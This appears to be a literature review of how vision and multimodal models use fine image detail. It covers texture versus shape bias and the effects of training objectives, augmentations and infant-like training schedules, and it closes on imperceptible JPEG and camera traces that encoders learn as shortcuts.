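Comparing checkpoints from a single training run keeps the architecture and dataset the same. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 from random initialization to epoch 65. They measured each checkpoint's accuracy on CIFAR-100, its texture bias on the cue-conflict images, and the share of accuracy it lost when the CIFAR images contained random noise.

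Accuracy rose throughout training, but texture bias, noise sensitivity and the model's agreement with people's ratings of image quality all peaked in the early epochs and then declined. So as the model became more robust, its responses to small distortions became less like people's. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues interpret these changes as a shift from low-level texture to more abstract shape.

The decline in texture bias supports part of the optimistic view, since neither the architecture nor the dataset changed, but it is weaker evidence about high frequencies. CIFAR images are so small that noise added to them reaches at most 16 cycles per image horizontally or vertically, even after enlargement. The test therefore measured sensitivity to fairly coarse noise, and the texture answers could also have depended on coarse patterns or colours. The experiment covers one training run and varied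 the length of training rather than the number of different images.

### Recent multimodal models

Many current systems answer questions about pictures using a pretrained image encoder attached to a language model. Studies of these systems show that fine detail still matters even after large-scale pretraining.

*SMSP* (2026) tests a CLIP image encoder on pictures that hide large characters in detailed backgrounds. When the characters were shown plainly, nearly all of the high-attention regions lay on them. When they were hidden, the share fell to 59.6%. Filtering out only the high frequencies raised it to 73.7%, so fine detail had drawn the encoder's attention away from the coarse shape. Because these pictures are designed to create that conflict, they can't show how often it happens in ordinary photographs.

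Less high-frequency reliance isn't always an improvement, because a multimodal model that lost all sensitivity to detail would read badly. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the top tenth of the frequency range from the image tokens inside the language model. For one way of feeding images into the model, this selectively harmed tasks that involve reading text and charts. The filter acted on the grid of tokens, so it removed differences between neighbouring tokens, which are much coarser than the finest detail in the pixels.

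*Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) gives the opposite impression. It describes how the text in a prompt directs attention to different image frequencies, and finds only 3 to 5% of the attention weight in the highest band. High-frequency corruptions changed the models' behaviour least in three of four experimental runs. The pattern was consistent across model sizes. But low attention weight doesn't rule out reliance on fine detail, because each token can already carry information about the detail inside its patch.

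*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well models and people detect patterns at each frequency. Models were mostly less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones. The pattern of sensitivity across frequencies varied greatly between models, and some showed no clear preference for any frequency. Because multimodal models differ this much, a single claim about the effect of scale is unlikely to hold for all of them.

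### An experiment that varies size and data independently

To separate the effects of model size and dataset size, researchers would need to train models of each size on datasets of each size. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) shows that this is feasible. It compares primate brains and behaviour with more than 600 models, trained from scratch under controlled conditions with different numbers of parameters and training images. Agreement with human behaviour kept improving with scale, while agreement with brain activity levelled off. Testing a similar set of models on filtered images could show how model size and dataset size each affect high-frequency reliance.

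The smaller datasets should be random subsets of the largest one, so that they contain the same kinds of image. Patch size, input resolution, objective and augmentations should stay constant. If every model makes the same number of passes through its data, the models with more data also receive more updates. Fixing the number of updates instead means that models with less data train on each image more often and may overfit. Running the grid both ways would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

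For each model, the researchers could remove one octave at a time and record R, the share of clean accuracy that the model loses. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, a simple analysis would fit

R = a + b·log N + c·log D + d·log N·log D

separately for each octave. If log N and log D are measured from the middle of the grid, b gives the effect of size at a typical amount of data, and c gives the effect of data at a typical size. The last term allows one effect to depend on the other, as it would if only large models benefited from more data. The optimistic view predicts that b or c is negative in the highest octaves. If b or c were negative there but positive in a middle octave, reliance would have moved to another band.

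The analysis would also need to compare models with similar clean accuracy, since larger models might keep more of their accuracy simply because they are better classifiers. Training each model several times from different random starting weights would show how much R varies by chance.

The effect of variety should be tested separately from the effect of dataset size, because larger datasets usually also include more cameras, websites and subjects. Researchers could keep the number of images constant and compare models trained on images from one source with models trained on images from many. If a faint signal happens to correlate with the labels in only one source, adding sources should weaken that correlation. Adding images from the same source would preserve the correlation and could help the model learn it.

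## How do training objectives and image augmentations change it?

Two models with the same architecture, size and training images can differ in how they use fine detail. The training objective determines which signals are worth learning, and augmentations make some of them unreliable. Experiments give good evidence that augmentation matters, but the effect of the objective is harder to isolate because most comparisons also vary the data, the augmentation or both.

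### What each objective rewards

Supervised training rewards any signal that helps predict the class label. Telling a cat from a fire engine requires little fine detail, but ImageNet also contains many dog breeds, some of which differ mainly in their coats.

An image-text contrastive model learns to match each image's vector to its caption's. Let u be the vector of an image, v the vector of its caption, and vₖ the vectors of all the captions in the batch. CLIP's loss for the image is

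−log( exp(u·v/τ) / Σₖ exp(u·vₖ/τ) )

where u·v is large when the two vectors point the same way, and τ sets how strongly the loss favours the closest match. A caption such as "my cat asleep on the sofa" doesn't mention single hairs, so they help only if they reveal something that the caption names, such as the breed.

Contrastive self-supervised models such as SimCLR and MoCo v3 use nearly the same formula, but v is the vector of a second view of the same photograph. Training makes the views by cropping, recolouring and often blurring the photograph. The cat's fur can appear in both views, so the network can use it to match them. If one view is blurred, the network has to match them using only what remains after the blur. The same reasoning applies to metadata traces.

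Masked-image models such as SimMIM and MAE predict the missing pixels of a photograph with many patches hidden. A visible patch of fur helps predict a hidden patch beside it, so this objective rewards learning local texture whether or not the texture identifies the animal. DINOv2 and DINOv3 train one network to match a second network's outputs for different crops of an image and to predict the second network's tokens for patches hidden from the first.

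### Contrastive and masked-image models

In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared two ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet without labels, the contrastive model MoCo v3 and the masked-image model SimMIM. They concluded from three tests that contrastive models use low frequencies and masked-image models use high ones.

Park and Kim's measure compares the strength of the highest frequency in a model's feature maps with that of the lowest. By this measure, high frequencies were much weaker in MoCo than in SimMIM. But the frequencies are measured on the coarse token grid, so the result is only weak evidence about fine detail in the image.

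MoCo's high frequencies could also become relatively weaker without the differences between tokens shrinking. In its later layers, the attention weights are almost the same for every token, so each layer adds nearly the same vector to all of them. Suppose two tokens have the values 3 and 1, and a layer adds 4 to both. The mean rises from 2 to 6 while the deviations stay at ±1, so the ratio of deviation to mean falls from 0.5 to 0.17.

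The other tests used linear probes on the two models' features. High-frequency random noise reduced SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo's. On images with altered textures, MoCo relied on shape more than a supervised ViT did, and SimMIM relied on it less.

SimMIM's probe is less accurate than MoCo's even on clean images, which could make it more fragile in general. After fine-tuning on class labels, SimMIM is the more accurate of the two. It is still more vulnerable to high-frequency noise, though by a much smaller margin, so lower accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pretraining therefore seems to affect sensitivity in a way that fine-tuning only partly removes.

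The comparison still doesn't isolate the objective, because MoCo v3 blurs and recolours its training views, whereas SimMIM only crops and flips its images. Park and colleagues came closer by training ViTs on a weighted sum of the two losses:

(1 − λ)·(masked-image loss) + λ·(contrastive loss)

In the mixed model with λ = 0.2, the early layers strengthened the high frequencies of the feature maps and the later layers weakened them. The mixed model was also more accurate than models trained with either loss alone. On the species photographs of iNaturalist 2018, for example, it scored 68.8%, compared with 62.1% for the masked-image loss and 66.2% for the contrastive loss. Changing the objective thus changes how a network processes differences between tokens, but this experiment did not test filtered images.

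### Fine detail in the features of DINO, SigLIP and CLIP

The November 2026 paper *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* trained and tested linear probes on images filtered to keep only frequencies of at least 32 cycles per image. The table gives the probes' accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets.

| Model | Pretraining | Accuracy on high-pass images | Share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
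| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 56.1% | 65% |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 49.5% | 60% |
| SigLIP | Image-text | 44.7% | 54% |
| CLIP | Image-text | 36.7% | 49% |

Both self-supervised models did better than both image-text models. General ability doesn't explain the whole difference, because DINOv2 is 4.8 points ahead of SigLIP on high-pass images even though their clean accuracy is about the same (roughly 83%, dividing one column by the other). But the gaps between models with the same kind of objective are larger. SigLIP beats CLIP by 8.0 points, and DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by 6.6.

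The pretraining images also differ. Meta built DINOv2's dataset by searching the web for pictures similar to those in curated collections, which included the training images of nine of the 11 test datasets. Meta removed near-copies of the test images, but DINOv2 could still have learned details especially useful for these classes.

Web-SSL is a DINO model trained on the images collected for MetaCLIP, an image-text model. Adding its features to SigLIP's raised accuracy on unfiltered images from 85.0% to 86.9%. Adding DINOv3's instead raised it to 88.3%, even though DINOv3 is smaller than Web-SSL. Some of DINOv3's advantage therefore probably comes from its images or training recipe.

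The paper suggests that DINOv3's ability to capture fine detail may explain why it helps SigLIP most on aircraft models (12.3 points) and EuroSAT's satellite images (4.7 points). This is plausible for aircraft, but EuroSAT's images are only 64 pixels wide. After enlargement to 224 pixels, they contain almost nothing above 32 cycles per image, so something else must explain most of the EuroSAT gain.

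These probes measure the information a model's features hold, which can differ from the information a classifier uses. The table therefore doesn't show that a classifier built on DINOv3 depends more on fine detail than one built on CLIP does. To test that, researchers would train the probe on ordinary photographs and then filter only the test images.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) shows that a ResNet-50 had most of the shape information but rarely based its answers on it. The network gave the correct shape for only 16.3% of the cue-conflict images. A linear classifier trained on the output of its last convolutional block identified the shape in 66.2% of them, where guessing would score about 6%.

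### Cropping, colour, blur and noise

Hermann and colleagues studied why networks trained on ImageNet prefer texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so the architecture did not seem to be the cause of the texture preference.

Hermann and colleagues then changed how they trained networks on ImageNet, starting with cropping. The standard method cuts out a random region with between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area and enlarges it to 224 pixels. A small region often loses the object's outline but keeps its surface. Enlarging the region also lowers its frequencies. A square region with 8% of the area is 28% as wide as the whole (square) picture, so fur at 56 cycles per image ends up at about 16. When they cropped only the centre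 of each photograph, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

The next table shows the results of adding one change after another to ResNet-50's training. Each change applies to a random half of the images unless stated otherwise. The middle columns give the share of all cue-conflict images that the network classified by each cue.

| Training | Shape bias | Correct shape | Correct texture | ImageNet accuracy |
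|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes applied to 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

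The share of correct shapes more than tripled, so the rise in shape bias didn't come only from a loss of texture recognition. But the network didn't necessarily rely less on high frequencies. Colour distortion alone raised shape bias to 25.8%, slightly more than blur alone (25.2%), even though changing a photograph's colours leaves most of its fine detail in place. Noise alone seemed to raise it most, to 30.7%, but all three of its cue-conflict figures are identical to those for colour and blur together, so one set may be a copying error.

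The same study separated augmentation from the training objective. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for a supervised one. But a supervised ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR's crops, colour changes and blur scored 40.4%, so the augmentations could account for the whole difference. Of two other self-supervised objectives, predicting how far an image had been rotated raised shape bias to 32.3%, while learning to group altered copies of the same image lowered it to 14.4%.

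Architecture mattered less in these experiments. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with self-attention over small neighbourhoods lowered shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. These models are small by current standards, but the SimCLR control suggests that some of the difference between MoCo and SimMIM may also come from blur and colour changes.

### Imitating infant vision

Newborn babies see a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained models on images that gradually gain sharpness, contrast and colour, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25.

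The blur depends on visual acuity. At 20/600, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 9 pixels in a 224-pixel image, which halves the strength of waves at just under 5 cycles per image. At 20/20, it gives 0.3 pixels, which has almost no effect.

For contrast, they take the Fourier transform of each image and delete every component whose power is below a threshold:

threshold = β · P_max · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

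P_max is the power of the image's strongest component, C is human contrast sensitivity (scaled from 0 to 1) at age t in months, and β and λ are constants. The threshold falls as the simulated child gets older.

A standard ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, a set of 1.5 million photographs in 565 classes, had a shape bias of 0.34. The schedule raised this to 0.90 in the version that favours shape most and to 0.70 in a milder version. The milder version was also more accurate than the standard network on sharp photographs, at 65.0% compared with 63.0%. It moves through four simulated months per epoch, so it reaches adult vision after 75 of its 300 epochs.

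Lu and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the three changes. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, blur alone 0.41, and all three together 0.85. They conclude that contrast sensitivity matters far more than blur.

However, the contrast threshold also removes fine detail, because high frequencies have little power in most photographs. Suppose power falls as 1/f² and the strongest component, usually the average brightness, has 100 times the power of a wave at 1 cycle per image. With β = 0.0001, one of the tested values, the threshold at birth would delete typical waves above 10 cycles per image. Unlike blur, it would keep a fine wave that is unusually strong, such as one from a long, sharp edge. The results therefore suggest that removing weak detail while keeping strong edges helps, but they don't separate the effect of contrast from that of frequency.

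Shape bias was lower when the researchers shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network received the same mix of degraded images in random order. The unshuffled schedule also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including two vision transformers, and in networks trained with self-supervised objectives.

Blurring the test images came closest to a direct frequency test. As blur increased, the network trained on the schedule lost accuracy much more slowly than the standard one, and its results were close to people's. It may have learned to rely less on fine detail, or it may have had more practice with blurred images. Testing it on high-pass images would show whether it can still use fine detail.

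Early training on line drawings can raise shape bias, as early training on coarse images can, even though thin lines contain strong high frequencies. In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) trained a small ResNet-18 on line drawings and then on colour photographs. It chose shape more often than a network trained only on the photographs.

### Starting with small images

*FastDINOv2* speeds up DINOv2's training by using small images first. For the first three-quarters of the epochs, the main crops are 112 pixels wide instead of 224, so they contain nothing above 56 cycles per image. The patches stay 16 pixels wide, so each covers twice as much of the image's width as usual. The last quarter uses full-sized images, with random noise added to one square region of each.

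The researchers tested the two parts of the method on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes trained on clean images.

| Test images | Standard DINOv2 | Small images first | Small images first, then noise patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.6% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Altered contrast | 51.5% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| Fog | 47.1% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 44.4% | 41.9% | 44.4% |
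| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 29.6% | 57.5% |

Starting training on small images made the model slightly worse on both blurred and noisy images. Blur removes fine detail and this kind of noise mostly disrupts it, so both results suggest that the model depended on fine detail a little more. The paper's text and numbers point to a high-frequency bias, although one caption calls it a low-frequency bias. The researchers attribute it to the model learning fine detail late in training and becoming more sensitive to it. But the differences are only about 2.5 points and could vary between training runs.

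The noise patches had a much larger effect, adding 28 points on images with Gaussian noise. But the complete method's heat map still had its weak band between the middle and high frequencies, so training with noise of all frequencies did not make the model equally robust at every frequency.

The gain in robustness also disappeared in a larger experiment with a ViT-B trained on all of ImageNet. The error on corrupted images was 56.7% for FastDINOv2 and 56.5% for standard DINOv2. FastDINOv2 took 10.3 days to train instead of 16.6, but its clean accuracy was 76.2%, down from 77.8% with standard DINOv2.

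Lu and colleagues' method and FastDINOv2 both start training on coarse images, but only the first produced a large shift towards shape. The results may be consistent, because blur alone had only a small effect in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Starting with coarse images does not seem to be enough to stop a network from relying on fine detail once that detail is available.

### Steering a model with words

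Changing the prompt can change which cue a model that answers questions about images follows, without further training. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested such models on the cue-conflict images with different prompts. Some prompts asked for the main "shape" or "texture". For others, they used a language model to write prompts and revise them based on the resulting scores.

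Different prompts moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, with little change in accuracy. The search for prompts used the same images as the final test, so the range may be somewhat smaller on new images. Instructions affect people similarly. In an earlier study, participants' shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when they were told to ignore shape.

Gavrikov and colleagues then tested frequency bias directly. They made 1,200 images by combining the lowest 30% of the frequencies in one photograph with the highest 70% in another. Low-frequency bias is the share of answers that matched the photograph supplying the low frequencies, out of all answers that matched either photograph.

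| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt favouring low frequencies | Prompt favouring high frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 34.5% | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 52.4% | 54.5% | 48.7% |

Changing the prompt moved this score by only about 6 points, compared with 23 for shape bias. Even with an image encoder of about 6 billion parameters, InternVL chose the high-frequency photograph almost twice as often as the low-frequency one under a neutral prompt. The high-frequency part also contains the sharp outlines of objects, so this doesn't mean that the model prefers detail people can't see.

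In these models the prompt doesn't affect the image encoder, so the image features are the same for every prompt. The experiment therefore shows that the features hold information about both cues and that the language model can change how much it uses each one. A shape bias measured with one prompt depends on both the model and the prompt.

### Which effects are causal?

The causal evidence is strongest for augmentation, because researchers changed it while keeping the network and dataset the same. In a separate *FastDINOv2* comparison of sensitivity, with equal numbers of epochs and full-sized images throughout, noise patches alone raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7%. The best evidence from filtered images comes from Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 ResNet-50s, where adversarial training left networks almost unable to recognise high-pass images. Experiments on cropping, colour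 changes and the infant-vision schedule show a causal effect on shape bias, which is only loosely linked to frequency.

The evidence on objectives is weaker. Mixing the contrastive and masked-image losses changed the feature maps, but the SimCLR control suggests that augmentation can produce similar effects. DINO models do better than CLIP and SigLIP on high-pass images, but their data and training recipes also differ, so the objective may not be the cause.

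In a better test, researchers would train a separate copy of one architecture with each objective, using the same captioned photographs, crops, colour changes and blur. They could then train a classifier on each model's features for ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy it loses when high frequencies are removed from the test images.

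## Do large pretrained models still use signals that people cannot see?

Large pretrained models still use signals that people cannot see, and some of those trained on the most images pick up such signals most strongly. The best-documented examples are metadata traces, the faint marks that cameras and editing leave in the pixels. JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each block, more coarsely at lower quality settings. Each camera model also sharpens, denoises and recolours photographs in its own way. None of this changes what a photograph shows, and most people wouldn't notice it at ordinary settings.

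### Reading the camera from the features

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 pretrained image encoders, including supervised, self-supervised and image-text models. They processed ImageNet photographs in different ways, froze each encoder and trained linear probes on its features to predict how each photograph had been processed. There were six JPEG settings (quality 75, 85 or 95, with full or reduced colour detail), three strengths of sharpening, three amounts of resizing and four interpolation methods, which are rules for computing new pixels during resizing. Guessing would be right 17% of the time for JPEG settings, 33% for sharpening, 33% for resizing and 25% for interpolation.

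The best image-text models exceeded 80% accuracy in predicting JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. Self-supervised models generally did worst, and interpolation was the hardest to predict for all three groups of models. An OpenCLIP ConvNeXt trained on about two billion captioned images had the highest accuracy on every kind of processing. Its features were still sensitive to these traces, even though its training set was more than a thousand times the size of ImageNet.

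Some of the processing would be visible to people, such as the strongest sharpening, which makes fine detail four times as strong. JPEG qualities between 75 and 95 are much harder to tell apart by eye, so the JPEG results are the best evidence about imperceptible signals.

To study cameras, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their camera data. A probe might guess the camera from a picture's content, since photographers often use long lenses for birds. The researchers therefore covered the central 95% of each picture, leaving a thin frame that was too little for the encoders to recognise ImageNet objects. They also made sure that no photographer had pictures in both the training set and the test set.

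Even so, every image-text model identified the camera's manufacturer with more than 20% accuracy, and some exceeded 30%. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would give 11%. No self-supervised model passed 30%, and some supervised models stayed below 20%. The gaps between the groups were smaller than for processing, and a self-supervised model did best on some camera settings. Accuracy was higher when less of the picture was covered, which suggests that content helps identify the manufacturer and that the control was needed.

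In another test, Ramos and colleagues left the photographs uncovered and found the ten with the most similar features to each query photograph. They then counted how many of the ten came from the same type of camera as the query (smartphone or other). With equal numbers of both types, chance would give about 50%.

| Encoder | Training | Neighbours with the same camera type |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | Image-text | 70.0% |
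| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Image-text | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | Self-supervised | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Supervised | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Self-supervised | 54.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | Supervised | 53.1% |

CLIP's 70% is well above the rest, but SigLIP is only 0.7 points ahead of MoCo v3, so the training objective alone doesn't explain the ranking. Some of CLIP's 70% may come from image content, because people photograph different things with phones than with other cameras. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-H/14 were both trained on ImageNet-22K, and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, groups photographs by camera slightly more. However, its input images were also larger (384 pixels against 224), and larger images can carry more of the traces.

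### Can the traces change an answer?

A model could store these traces without any effect on how it classifies a picture, but they could also matter. Suppose the features of a test photograph of a cat have a similarity of 0.80 to those of another cat photograph and 0.75 to those of a fox photograph, and that sharing a JPEG setting adds 0.10. If both photographs share the test photograph's setting, or neither does, the other cat is closer by 0.05. If only the fox photograph shares it, the fox is closer, by 0.85 to 0.80.

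Ramos and colleagues created these situations with ImageNet and iNaturalist, classifying each test image by its nearest neighbours among labelled images. In one version, labelled images of the correct class had the same processing as the test image, and all others had different processing. In the other, only images of the wrong classes had the same processing as the test image.

Accuracy for some models changed considerably between the two versions. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly had none. Accuracy changed most for image-text models and some supervised models, mainly ConvNeXts, and least for self-supervised models.

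The test is deliberately extreme, since it needs a different set of labelled images for each test image. Accuracy was usually only slightly below the baseline when the processing was assigned at random. It was also only slightly lower when every labelled image differed from the test image in the same way, as in most robustness tests. A model can therefore pass an ordinary robustness test and still make mistakes when the test image's processing matches that of labelled images from the wrong class.

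The camera test used 730 pairs of photographs taken for the study. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The model had to find a photograph's partner among many others. All 47 encoders did worse when the other photographs came from the same type of camera as the query than when they came from the other type. One encoder fell from almost perfect to below 85%. The pairs control for content much better than the Flickr photographs do, but old and new cameras can also differ visibly in colour and contrast, so the effect may not come only from imperceptible signals.

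### Why would a model learn them?

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) propose that the traces are useful during pretraining because they correlate with what the pictures show. If many pictures of one class come from the same website, they may share its JPEG setting. The network can then lower its loss by detecting that setting.

They measured this correlation with Cramér's V, a standard measure of association between two sets of categories. The calculation starts from a table that counts the images with each combination of class and JPEG setting:

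V = √( χ² / (n · min(r − 1, c − 1)) )

Here n is the number of images, and r and c are the numbers of rows and columns. χ² is the sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count over all cells of the table, where the expected counts assume that class and setting are unrelated. V is 0 if class and setting are unrelated and 1 if the association is as strong as possible.

Suppose 60 of 100 cat photographs have JPEG quality 75 and 40 have quality 95, while the numbers are reversed for 100 fox photographs. Each expected count is 50, so χ² = 4 × 10²/50 = 8 and Cramér's V = √(8/200) = 0.2.

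Stojnić and colleagues found a V of 0.047 for the usual ImageNet and 0.067 for ImageNet-22K. Both values are low, and some of each could be due to chance. When there are more classes than JPEG settings, V averages about √((number of classes − 1)/(number of images)) even with no true association, which is 0.028 for ImageNet and 0.039 for ImageNet-22K. Stojnić and colleagues don't mention correcting for chance. If the published values are uncorrected, subtracting the part of V² expected by chance lowers V to roughly 0.038 and 0.054, so ImageNet-22K still has the stronger association.

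They then compared public models pretrained on each dataset: ConvNeXt, Swin, ViT and FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts several patch sizes. The ImageNet-22K models consistently encoded more metadata, and their classifications depended more on it. This contradicts the idea that a larger dataset removes imperceptible shortcuts. But the training recipes differed somewhat, and ImageNet-22K also has finer classes, which could encourage a network to keep more detail of every kind.

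The same data can have a different effect on how much models rely on visible shortcuts. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports that pretraining on ImageNet-22K can make models less vulnerable to misleading objects and backgrounds. A model may therefore become more robust to shortcuts that people can check for while becoming more sensitive to ones they can't see.

### Changing the correlation on purpose

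Comparing public models can't isolate the effect of a correlation between JPEG settings and class labels, so Stojnić and colleagues varied its strength. They combined 11 quality levels from 75 to 95 with two ways of storing colour to get 22 JPEG settings, and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. Each training image received its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. This makes Cramér's V, which measures the strength of the correlation, roughly equal to p. They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each value of p.

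As p increased, a probe could predict the JPEG setting from the features more accurately, and the setting interfered more with classification. When class and setting were strongly correlated, accuracy on ordinary test images also fell. But accuracy rose when the test images had the same correlation as the training images, so the network was using the settings to classify images. About 45 classes share each setting, so a setting can't identify a class by itself, but at p = 1 it would narrow 1,000 classes down to about 45.

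Probes for resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture also improved as p rose, although only the JPEG settings were tied to the classes. The network seems to have become more sensitive to low-level traces in general. Results were similar for ResNet-50, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, and in an experiment that tied the amount of resizing to the class, so the effect isn't specific to convolutional networks or JPEG.

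In both a normally trained ResNet-50 and one trained with a strong JPEG correlation, metadata was easy to predict after the second of five blocks and even easier after the third. In the later blocks, prediction got worse for the normally trained network but kept improving for the other.

The experiment is well controlled for values of p above zero because all these training sets contain the same mix of settings. At p = 0, a probe could hardly predict the JPEG setting, but it did better on a network trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as evidence that the original images contain a natural correlation. However, random recompression is also a form of augmentation, so it could make a network less sensitive to JPEG even if there were no correlation to remove.

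In another experiment that raises the same doubt, they trained networks on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. A probe still predicted later JPEG settings with 29.9% accuracy and resizing with 61.6%, similar to the results for networks trained on ImageNet. They suggest that the generator imitates the traces in its training images. JPEG and resizing may also alter fine detail that is legitimately useful to a network, which would cause some sensitivity even without any correlation between metadata and class.

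### Camera settings and captions

Stojnić and colleagues ran a similar experiment on image-text training. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a newer version of the LAION collection, still include their camera data. The researchers grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and found that camera settings vary with the topic. Football pictures, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

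They made three training sets of 6.4 million images each. The first was a random sample. For the second, they kept only images from the 40 most common topics for each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity, which strengthened the correlation. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which weakened it. Then they trained ResNet-50s with CLIP's loss.

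| Training set | Cramér's V | Interference from camera type | Accuracy on ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger correlation | 0.396 | Highest | Lowest |
| Random sample | 0.255 | Middle | Middle |
| Weaker correlation | 0.166 | Tends to be lowest | Highest |

ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-T gave consistent results. All three sets have the same number of images, so dataset size can't explain the differences. Selecting images by topic also changes what the pictures show, although topics common in the random sample remained common in the other two sets. Probes for camera settings gave less clear results, so the evidence mainly supports the claim that the traces interfered more. It is weaker for the claim that the features held more information about the traces.

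### Why more data doesn't remove the signal

In the cat and fox example, 60% of cat photographs and 40% of fox photographs have JPEG quality 75, so finding it in a new photograph should multiply the odds of "cat" by 1.5. Because this factor depends on the proportions, it stays the same even with a million photographs of each animal.

More photographs make the proportions easier to estimate. With 100 per class, each percentage has a sampling error of about 5 points, so two classes with no true difference could easily appear to differ. With a million per class, the error is about 0.05 points. A larger dataset therefore removes accidental correlations but makes real ones easier to learn. Wang's account of high-frequency reliance, in which fine detail happens to correlate with the labels of a finite dataset, applies only to accidental correlations.

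If the larger dataset also has a stronger correlation, as ImageNet-22K seems to, the signal becomes both more useful and easier to learn. Weakening the correlation works because it changes the proportions. If quality 75 were equally common among cats and foxes, the factor would be 1 and the setting would provide no evidence, however many photographs there were.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, make a similar argument about a task in which networks identify the dataset a photograph came from. Their networks chose correctly among three web datasets for 84 to 87% of photographs. People in an earlier study were right 45.4% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. The datasets contain images of different original sizes, and shrinking them to 224 pixels leaves different marks. The networks also assigned 75 to 83% of meaningless computer-generated textures 100 pixels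 wide to DataComp, the dataset with the most images of about that size.

Networks get better at identifying which dataset an image came from as they train on more images, and earlier researchers took this as a sign that they learn general patterns in what the pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou point out that more images also give the network a better estimate of each dataset's image sizes. They didn't test the two explanations separately by training networks on more images with the size differences removed.

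The same problem can arise in medicine. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) warns that if one hospital contributes mostly malignant samples and another mostly benign ones, a model can use differences in staining or scanning as a shortcut. Some of these differences are visible to people.

### Reducing the sensitivity

Augmentation can make the traces less useful even when the correlation remains. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style ViT-B/32 on 15 million captioned photographs with and without blur, colour jitter (random changes to the colours) and random conversion to greyscale. With these augmentations, a probe was much worse at predicting the processing, and processing affected classification much less. The effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. SigLIP also trains without heavy augmentation but encodes less about JPEG than other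 image-text models, so a lack of augmentation can't be the whole reason image-text models encode traces.

Stojnić and colleagues tested the augmentations on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Blur alone clearly reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. Blur, colour jitter and greyscale together substantially reduced both. DINOv2 uses this combination in training, which may help explain its low sensitivity.

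They also developed a correction for trained models. It adds one linear layer after the frozen encoder and alternates between two training steps. The first trains a classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output. The second trains the layer to reduce that classifier to chance accuracy, push apart the features of images with the same setting, and keep the features close to the originals. The next table compares the augmentations with this correction, using ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The interference columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between the favourable and unfavourable versions of each test.

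| Method | JPEG setting predicted | Manufacturer predicted | JPEG interference | Camera interference | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Augmentations | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Corrective layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

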